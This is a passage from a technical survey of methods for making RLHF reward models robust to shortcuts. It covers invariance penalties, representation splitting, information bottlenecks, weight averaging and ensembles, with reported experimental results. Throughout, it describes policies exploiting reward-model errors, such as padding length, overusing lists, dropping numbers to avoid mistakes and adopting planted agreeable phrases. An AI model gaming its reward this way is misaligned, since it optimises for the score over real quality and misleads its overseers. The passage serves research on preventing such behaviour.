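$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \times (\text{dependence of the reward on the feature})$$

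A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the dependence, but it may also remove more real information about quality. The methods differ in how they measure dependence and in whether the developer has to name the feature first.

### Invariant risk minimization

The best-known invariance method assumes that a genuine sign of quality predicts people's choices in the same way everywhere, while a shortcut predicts them better in some data than in others. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM). IRM needs training data from several environments, meaning sources in which the shortcut is related to the labels to different degrees. It then looks for a representation $\Phi$ for which the same predictor $w$ is the best one in every environment $e$:

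$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e \mathcal{L}_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} \mathcal{L}_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

This is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty. For a reward model it would be

$$\min_r \sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}_e(r) + \lambda \left(\frac{d\,\mathcal{L}_e(w \cdot r)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

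The penalty is zero when scaling all the rewards slightly up or down would not improve the fit in any environment.

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another. The best reward for length is 1.39 points in the first and 0.41 in the second. A compromise of 0.85 is too small for the first and too large for the second, so the penalty is positive. It falls to zero only when the reward for length is zero. If correct answers win 75% of the time in both datasets, a reward of 1.10 for correctness is best in both, and the penalty is zero.

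If the longer response instead won 70% of the time in both datasets, IRM would keep the whole length shortcut. Separate datasets might work as environments for length because the longer response wins more often in some than in others. It wins more often than not in WebGPT, while in one Skywork dataset the rejected responses are longer on average. But datasets also differ in what makes an answer good. If careful arithmetic matters more in one and tact in another, IRM could discard both. A developer could also group the data into environments by annotator, topic or the language model that wrote the responses. Subsampling could create environments where the longer response wins at different rates, but that requires identifying the shortcut first.

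*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves two limits on IRM. With linear models, IRM reliably discards the shortcuts only if there are more environments than shortcut features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses shortcuts also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the correct one. With nonlinear models, a predictor can almost eliminate the penalty on the training environments but still behave like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different data. The second result is worrying for reward models because policy optimization produces responses unlike those in the training data.

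Ye and colleagues add that IRM and group DRO rely on labels for the shortcut, which preference data often lack. The main experiments covered in this section do not include IRM, so they can't show how it compares with the methods below. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a related attempt by Ovinnikov and colleagues (2024), who added an invariance penalty when learning reward functions from demonstrations, a different problem from learning from preference pairs.

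### Removing linear correlation

ODIN (2024) was an early method that penalized dependence on length directly. It gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$), and their sum predicts the annotators' choices. With $\ell$ for length and $\rho$ for the correlation within a training batch, the penalty is

$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

This drives the quality head's correlation with length toward zero and the length head's toward one. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. ODIN performed nearly as well as RRM in Liu and colleagues' comparison but did worse than an unrepaired reward model in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

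PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, handles several named shortcuts at once. A short script can measure simple ones such as length, and a language model can rate others such as tone. With $\Phi_j$ for the measurement of shortcut $j$ and $\Delta r$ for the chosen response's lead, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K(y_w, y_l)\big)\Big] + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r, \Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

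In the first term, $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting $K$ raises the lead that the reward model must reach on similar pairs, so those pairs have more influence on training. If the lead is 1 point and $\lambda_1$ is 1, a pair with identical shortcut features influences training nearly twice as much as a pair with very different ones. This makes sense because a shortcut can't explain the choice between two responses that share it. The second term is a correlation penalty like ODIN's. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy on unfamiliar preference data is higher and that the resulting policies use shortcuts less.

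One weakness of correlation penalties is that correlation only measures linear relationships. If a reward model gives 0 points to a 100-word response, 3 to a 200-word response and 0 to a 300-word response, its scores have no correlation with length, but a policy trained on it would still learn to write 200 words whatever the question.

The second weakness is that ODIN and PRISM calculate the correlation over a batch that mixes prompts. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, this pooled correlation was zero even though the reward model scored the longest answer to each prompt highest. Training can produce the same result by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that call for long answers, which eliminates the penalty without changing the Bradley-Terry loss or the policy's behavior. Developers can prevent this by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length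 before calculating the correlation.

### Matching the distribution of scores

A more ambitious goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would receive the same reward if its length changed and everything that doesn't depend on length stayed the same. Training for this directly would require edited responses, and a faithful 50-word version of a 100-word answer is hard to write. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) therefore enforces statistical independence between reward and length instead, which follows from counterfactual invariance in the paper's causal model.

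They sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' reward distributions. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between two distributions' averages over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of smooth functions:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

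Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. Unlike a correlation, this penalty would detect the preference for 200-word answers. But independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. A reward model that favors extra length on half of the prompts and penalizes it on the other half could still satisfy independence.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty, one for marginal independence and one for conditional independence. The marginal version compares length bins across all responses, while the conditional version compares them separately among chosen and rejected responses.

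Suppose 70 of 100 chosen responses are long, compared with 30 of 100 rejected ones, and the annotators made no mistakes. A perfect reward model gives each chosen response 1 point and each rejected one 0, so long responses average 0.7 points and short ones 0.3. This model violates marginal independence, even though it doesn't use length. Equalizing the averages would mean subtracting 0.4 points from every long response, which would create a bias against length. The perfect model does satisfy conditional independence, because all chosen responses score 1 and all rejected ones score 0, whatever their length.

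The conditional version fails when the annotators are biased. If length has no connection with quality but helps a response win, a short response must be better than a long one to be chosen. The short chosen responses are then better on average than the long ones, so a reward model has to add points for length to score the two groups equally. The marginal version is correct in this case. A partly informative feature such as length combines both situations, so neither version is exactly right for it.

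**Results.** Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B in all their experiments and trained policies with PPO. In three sets of product, business and film reviews, they planted a shortcut by keeping only positive reviews that mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The policies then classified new reviews as positive or negative. The bias score below is zero when mentioning a concept has no effect on the prediction. Each figure is an average over three concepts, ignoring the direction of the bias.

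| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| | Accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| | Accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| | Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The conditional version reduced the bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB its accuracy fell almost to chance (50%). A developer who measured only the bias would have chosen this version without noticing the loss of accuracy.

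In the length experiments, both versions won more often against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did. Wang and colleagues also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt, and shorter responses moved up the ranking as $\lambda$ increased. Subtracting the same number of points from every response to a prompt wouldn't change their ranking, so it can't explain this result.

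The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. With the ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal version of the penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%. But the users in this dataset always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not whether it reduces sycophancy or makes the policy less willing to agree with users who are right.

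### Penalizing mutual information

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both earlier approaches because correlation misses nonlinear relationships and forcing whole distributions to match may erase real differences between groups of responses. Its method, DIR, penalizes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent.

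Mutual information is hard to calculate for a large network, so DIR estimates an upper bound with a small classifier. Let $b_i$ record whether the chosen response in pair $i$ is the longer one, and let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The classifier $q$ learns to predict $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

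$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

If half of the chosen responses are longer, the penalty is about 1.1 when the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and zero when the classifier can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails.

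The reward is usually a linear function of the representation, in which case the chosen response's lead depends only on $\Delta h$. Minimizing the penalty then makes the average lead the same whether the chosen response is longer or shorter. This is closer to conditional than to marginal independence, because longer responses may still win more often. Because the penalty uses differences within a pair, the reward model also can't reduce it by lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt.

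Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and tested three shortcuts. Length bias was already present, but they planted the other two in the training data.

| Test | Ordinary training | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length on *RM-Bench* | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Prefers bold text to the same text without it | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Prefers a list to the same text without it | 92.5% | 52.0% |
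| Accuracy when rejected responses begin "Yes, you are right." | 79.7% | 86.2% |

DIR almost eliminated the planted formatting shortcuts, and average accuracy over the four parts of RewardBench rose from 84.5% to 88.7%. But it barely changed the natural shortcut, length, which accounted for 28% of the variance in rewards before the repair and 22% after. One possible reason is that $b_i$ records which response is longer but not by how much. The reward model also acquired its preference for length from data in which the chosen responses were shorter on average, so the shortcut may have come from something more complicated than the label that DIR penalizes.

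The phrase test also shows signs of overcorrection. A reward model that ignored "Yes, you are right." would be equally accurate with and without it. In one of Li and colleagues' settings where the phrase appeared mostly in rejected responses during training, adding it to rejected test responses raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9% for DIR and from 86.0% to 88.9% for ordinary training. DIR's model apparently still used the phrase as a sign of a bad answer. Differences of a few points could be noise, but the phrase raised DIR's accuracy in all three such settings.

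A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained using PPO with DIR's length-corrected reward model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.9% for the best rival method. About three-quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one trivia benchmark. On open-ended prompts, the DIR policy beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons, and its answers were 10% shorter (679 tokens instead of 754). Li and colleagues did not check whether the policy used more formatting or flattery instead in these runs.

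They did train reward models with two penalties at once, one for length and one for the planted phrase, which gives a rare view of how repairs interact. The table shows their results when 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase:

| Penalty | Correlation with length | Accuracy with the phrase added | *RM-Bench* hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6% | 39.9% |
| Length only | 0.424 | not reported | 44.3% |
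| Phrase only | not reported | 88.6% | not reported |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% | 46.9% |

Adding the second penalty weakened both repairs. The reward model with both penalties kept less than a third of the improvement on the phrase, although it did best on the hard set, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The penalties interfered much less when the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs. A developer who combines penalties should measure dependence on each shortcut again, because the separate results may not carry over.

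### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues avoid naming the shortcut. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's representation $h$ into a causal part $z^c$, which should contain what determines quality, and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, which should contain everything else. Only $z^c$ feeds the reward. The loss combines four aims:

- The reward calculated from $z^c$ must predict the annotators' choices.
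- A compression penalty limits how much information each part can hold.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct $h$, so that the model can't simply throw information away.
- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to predict the annotators' choices from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

No term in this loss directly keeps length out of $z^c$. The adversary removes from $z^{nc}$ information that predicts the annotators' choices, including information about shortcuts such as length. The reconstruction term then encourages the model to store that information in $z^c$, where it can influence the reward. The design should therefore work best on the least dangerous features, those that don't predict the annotators' choices.

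The experimental results are better than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics problems and on human preferences about conversations. In one experiment, they put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected conversation responses, then tested on data where the phrase was equally common in both.

| Reward model | Conversations with the planted phrase | Unfamiliar mathematics problems |
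|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 83.0% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| MMD | 67.1% | 83.6% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 85.6% |

CausalRM scored only 1.7 points lower than when trained on clean data, while the ordinary model scored 11.4 points lower. Removing CausalRM's adversary lowered its score by 3.3 points, so the adversary does help, though this result doesn't explain why. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the stock opening it uses doesn't express agreement with anything the user said, so the result applies only to stock openings.

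On the mathematics problems, the baselines gave long solutions lower rewards. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the average reward across groups, which was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for MMD and 0.03 for CausalRM. CausalRM clearly improved on the baselines, but their bias was against long solutions. The usual length bias favors long answers, and this result doesn't show whether CausalRM can remove it.

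Yang and colleagues also checked that the repair had not removed real information, which few other studies do. They changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, which would not lower the reward if the model had become insensitive to everything. The reward fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM and 65.0% with the ordinary model. Changing a wrong final answer to the correct one gave almost the same figures.

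Policies trained with PPO on CausalRM solved 74.0% of the familiar mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model. GoalRM, which doesn't separate causal from non-causal features, reached 72.5%, so most of the gain doesn't require the separation. In conversations, a judge preferred CausalRM's policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's policy 12.1% of the time. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary reward model.

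### What the guarantees assume

CausalRM includes a proof that the causal part can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in the shortcuts, and that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in all of them. But training doesn't use separate environments, and no term in the loss enforces the second assumption. The theorem therefore describes what a successful separation would achieve but doesn't guarantee that CausalRM will find one.

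*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two results of this kind. The first requires a label $S$ for the shortcut, such as the length of the response. It assumes that hidden variables generate the text through a reversible process, and that changing $S$ changes the probability of any event that depends on the shortcut variables. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly can recover the bias-free variables, defined as the largest set of hidden variables independent of $S$.

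This definition is a problem for partly informative features. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the method treats it as part of the shortcut and discards it.

The second result needs no label for the shortcut but relies on differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and that the weights differ enough between annotators to tell these variables apart. The two further conditions that matter most in practice are that every annotator responds to all the real signs of quality and that no shortcut influences every annotator. If every annotator likes long answers, the method can't distinguish length from quality. IRM fails for the same reason when a shortcut is equally predictive in every environment.

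Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a shortcut label on text. Their method, CARD, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text and reconstructs it, with an added penalty that makes part of the compressed version independent of $S$. It then trains a reward model on that part alone. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the correct label in the test data and reported each method's worst accuracy:

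| Reward model | Planted agreement phrase | Planted concept in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| MMD | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained model to beat random scores on both tasks, but its accuracy of about 60% is too low for practical use. All the models used representations from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and Ng and colleagues did not train any policies. Their results support separating the representation but do not show that it works at the scale of current reward models.

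### Compressing the representation

InfoRM also needs no label for the shortcut, and it has the most policy-training results of these methods. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, base it on the information bottleneck, a technique that compresses an input while keeping what is needed for a prediction. With $X$ for the responses, $S$ for their compressed representation and $Y$ for the annotator's choice, InfoRM maximizes

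$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

The first term is the information the representation holds about the choice, and the second is any further information it holds about the responses. In practice, the encoder adds random noise to the representation, and a penalty keeps the representation's distribution close to a standard normal.

Compression removes details that don't help predict the annotators' choices, but a shortcut does help, so compression doesn't target it. Length may even survive compression better than quality, because a single number can represent length, while factual accuracy takes far more information. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism, pointing out that no part of the objective refers to the biased feature.

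The accuracy results fit this criticism. Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM from four language models on the same conversation data that Yang and colleagues used. Compared with ordinary training, InfoRM raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness. A method that removed formatting or length shortcuts should gain more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, although averaging over RM-Bench's easy and hard sets could hide some of the improvement.

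Policies trained with InfoRM clearly beat those trained with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty. With Llama 2 7B, for example, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's policy on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and the other policy on 13.9%. But the ordinary reward model did much better on harmlessness prompts when a KL penalty was added. Against that combination, InfoRM's policy lost slightly more often than it won with Llama 3 8B (27.3% against 25.1%) and lost more clearly with Qwen 2.5 7B (37.8% against 29.7%). Miao and colleagues also found that InfoRM's results on these prompts declined late in training, a sign that the policy was still exploiting errors.

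They noticed that the responses GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to this distance, measured relative to how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. With this penalty, the policies did better on all four sets of test prompts, especially the two about safety. Unlike the other repairs in this section, the penalty restrains the policy during training and leaves the reward model's shortcuts in place.

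InfoRM did much worse in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Its policy solved only 48.0% of the familiar problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning, and had begun to stop early or omit the required format for the final answer. The reward model was also largely insensitive to final answers, since changing a correct one to a wrong one lowered the reward only 29.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues used the compression strength that InfoRM's developers recommend, which is nominally 100 times CausalRM's, so too much compression may have removed the information about correctness. A developer who uses a bottleneck should test several strengths and check each one with edits that change only the quality of the answer. The next section covers a keyword test that also included InfoRM.

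### Letting the prompt set the reward for length

Full invariance to length is wrong whenever some prompts need longer answers than others. Suppose half the prompts ask for a simple fact, and the longer answer is better 40% of the time. The other half ask for an explanation, and the longer answer is better 75% of the time. A reward model that can measure only length should score the longer answer 0.41 points lower than the shorter one on fact prompts and 1.10 points higher on explanation prompts. Ordinary training with a single reward for length scores it 0.30 points higher on both, which is too high for facts and too low for explanations. Full invariance scores the two answers equally, which reduces the error on facts but increases it on explanations. Removing the length direction from a finished reward model, which a later section covers, has the same limitation.

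One alternative is to keep a length reward but let its size depend on the prompt:

$$r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + a(x)\, r_L(y)$$

ODIN sets $a(x)$ to zero for every prompt. An adaptive method would make it negative for simple facts and positive for explanations. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose experiments showed that balancing by length can do harm, argue for adaptive correction in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Their method, ALBM, came closest to DIR in Li and colleagues' main experiment, averaging 63.9% against DIR's 66.2%, with slightly longer answers (722 tokens against 679). But most of the nine benchmarks have short, checkable answers, so they would not reveal a policy that had become too brief on prompts that call for a long explanation, which is the failure adaptive methods are meant to prevent.

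A developer could also keep one of the penalties above but apply it to excess length instead of total length, measuring the excess against the typical length of good answers to similar prompts. The reward model could then favor a long explanation over a short one without rewarding padding beyond the typical length. Alternatively, the developer could write the desired length into some of the training prompts and label responses by whether they comply, so that the reward model learns to prefer the length the prompt specifies.

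All these options still need labels that distinguish useful length from padding, and ordinary preference labels mix the two. If annotators in the example overvalue length by 0.4 points on every prompt, an adaptive model will learn about 0 for facts and +1.5 for explanations. The difference between these values is right, but both are too high. A small set of careful human judgements on matched pairs would then be enough to estimate the error and subtract it everywhere. If the error varies across prompts, the developer would need such judgements for each kind of prompt.

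## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Unlike the repairs covered so far, weight averaging changes neither the training data nor the loss. A developer trains the same reward model several times on the same preference pairs, then averages the weights into one model so that errors peculiar to each run partly cancel. The developer doesn't have to identify a shortcut first, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. But errors can cancel only if they differ between runs, and every run may learn the same shortcut from the data.

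### How WARM works

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced weight averaging for reward models. Their method has three steps:

1. Take one pre-trained language model, already fine-tuned on good responses, and add an output layer that produces the score. Train this layer alone at first, so that its random starting values don't distort the language model's features.
2. Fine-tune $M$ copies of this model on the preference data. Each copy sees the pairs in a different order and uses slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
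3. Average the $M$ sets of parameters: $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i$.

Averaging helps only if the copies differ. To make them more varied, Ramé and colleagues also started some copies from earlier points in the first fine-tuning run. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

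The merged model approximates an ensemble, which runs all $M$ models and averages their scores. If the copies have stayed close together, the score of each is roughly

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) + \nabla_\phi r_{\bar\phi}(x,y)\cdot(\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

The differences $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ add up to zero, so the average of the $M$ scores is approximately the score of the merged model. Scoring a response with the merged model takes as much computation as with a single reward model, whereas an ensemble of six takes six times as much.

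### Why the copies need a shared starting point

Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary neural networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $x$ as $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Swapping the two units doesn't change the network's outputs. But averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

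Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained model avoids this problem because the units start out in the same places and don't move far. The resulting models are usually linearly connected, meaning that performance doesn't dip along the straight line between their parameters. For reward models, Ramé and colleagues state the condition in terms of accuracy. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

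They confirmed this on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by policies that the reward models had not seen in training. The merged models were more accurate than the separate ones, which scored about 76%, but by less than one percentage point.

### What WARM improved

Ramé and colleagues ran all their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each training pair. To test the effect of label noise, they reversed 25% of the training labels and compared two merged models with an ensemble of the same two. The merged model agreed with the reversed labels much less often, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs but more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

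The gains in policy training were much larger. A policy trained on a merge of six reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. With best-of-N sampling, the summary picked by the merged model beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time. Merging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Even with ten, the policy's scores eventually fell during training when Ramé and colleagues checked them with a larger reward model.

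PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training pairs. If PaLM-L overvalues long summaries, the reward models will learn the same preference, and PaLM-L will then rate the longer summaries as better. The win rates are therefore good evidence that WARM handles noise and unfamiliar responses, but they can't show whether it removed a shortcut in the labels.

### Averaging the scores instead

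An ensemble keeps its members separate, so a developer can combine their scores in ways that a merged model doesn't allow. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

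Suppose four members score a bad response at 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The mean is 2, so the mistake still doubles the reward. Using the lowest score instead gives 1. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalized score is $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$.

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, with a large gold reward model in place of people. Each ensemble had five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and their scores were combined by using the mean, the lowest score, or a penalized score. With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, all three methods raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the mean still led to overoptimization with the wrong labels, while the other two methods did not. With PPO, the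 lowest score and the penalized score prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Later results are less favorable to the lowest score. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and tested the same three methods on RewardBench. A single model was 82.9% accurate, the mean 84.8%, the penalized score 84.0% and the lowest score 82.4%. A penalty for disagreement would be most useful on unfamiliar material, but the five models disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on the unfamiliar material tested (mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese).

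In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out another problem with using the lowest score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so each member can add its own constant to all of its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. Suppose one member scores two responses at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the second member alone decides the outcome, only because its scores are lower. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Even then, they found the lowest score generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious methods had a slight advantage for small reward models on summaries. That may explain why Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used reward models with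 only 44 million parameters, got better results with cautious methods.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and they looked at what the policies wrote. They trained policies with PPO against ensembles of five:

- On conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were in list format. After training, about half of the policy's responses were.
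- On summaries, the preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The policy's summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- With a reward for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

The ensemble prevented none of these changes because its members rewarded the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give a useful measure of uncertainty for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but not for responses far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy toward those distant responses, where the members can all be wrong in the same way.

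A simple model shows what averaging can and can't do. Suppose the score that reward model $i$ gives a response is

$$r_i = q + 0.3\,s + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $s$ is the amount of the shortcut, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error that is independent between models and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five models leaves $q + 0.3\,s$ unchanged, since all five contain it, and reduces the independent error to $0.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.22$. If quality and the shortcut are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the results are as follows:

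| | One model | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Independent error (standard deviation) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Share of the error variance due to the shortcut | 26% | 64% | 100% |
| Best-of-16: gain in quality | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Best-of-16: gain in the shortcut | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Averaging five models improves the quality of the selected response by 8%, but it also increases the shortcut by 8%. Averaging reduces noise in the scores, so best-of-N sampling more closely follows everything the models agree on, including the shortcut. A developer who measured only quality could mistakenly conclude that the shortcut had become weaker.

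Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't help either. On average, it lowers every response's score by about the same amount, so the shortcut keeps its weight of 0.3. The remaining independent error is 0.33, larger than with the mean. Taking the lowest score protects against a shortcut only if at least one of the five models lacks it.

In reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, the 0.3 points of reward from one extra unit of the shortcut multiply the odds of a response by about 20 at the optimum, with or without averaging. A single model's independent error of 0.5 points multiplies them by about 148, while the averaged model's error of 0.22 points multiplies them by about 9. A policy trained on the single model would therefore mostly exploit that model's own errors, while a policy trained on the average would mostly exploit the shortcut.

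**Separate pre-training.** Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether the members of an ensemble share fewer errors when they are more varied. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then compared ensembles of reward models built from all five language models with ensembles built from just one. With best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 90% for one with separate pre-training.

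Separate pre-training also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Reward models from the same pre-training run tended to overrate each other's top choices, which suggests that some of their errors come from the pre-trained language model rather than the preference data. But even the separately pre-trained ensembles led to the lists and long summaries described above.

Weight averaging can't benefit from separate pre-training, because the merged models must share a starting point. An ensemble can combine separately pre-trained models, and its developer doesn't have to pre-train them, since several companies release open language models. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from three families of language model and differed in how they treated verbose answers, so averaging their scores might help with verbosity. But all five scored a plain wrong answer above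 a hedged one, so their average would too.

Ensembles that need less compute usually share more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) builds an ensemble from a single reward model with three output layers. PPO overoptimized less with this model than with an ordinary reward model. However, the three output layers all use the same features. A comparison that *UMM-RM* (2025) cites found that members with separate adapters, small sets of extra parameters spread through the network, resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers.

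### Weight averaging favors what every run learns

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too. Their theory suggests the problem could be somewhat worse than with an ensemble.

The theory uses a simplified two-layer network. The first layer selects features, and each run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. The second layer gives weights to the selected features. With many runs, and with $|z_j|^2$ for the strength of the feature, a response's score has size

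$$\text{ensemble: } \sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{merged weights: } \sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2$$

The square appears because a feature has to pass through both layers. Averaging the first layers multiplies its strength by $p_j$, and averaging the second layers multiplies it by $p_j$ again. A feature that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its strength in the ensemble but only 4% in the merged model. Ramé and colleagues use this to explain the label-noise result, since each run memorizes reversed labels through different accidental details.

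WARM describes the features that survive averaging as invariant and compares its method to invariant risk minimization. But invariant risk minimization needs environments in which the shortcut predicts the labels to different degrees. The runs in WARM all use the same data, so a shortcut that predicts the labels does so in every run.

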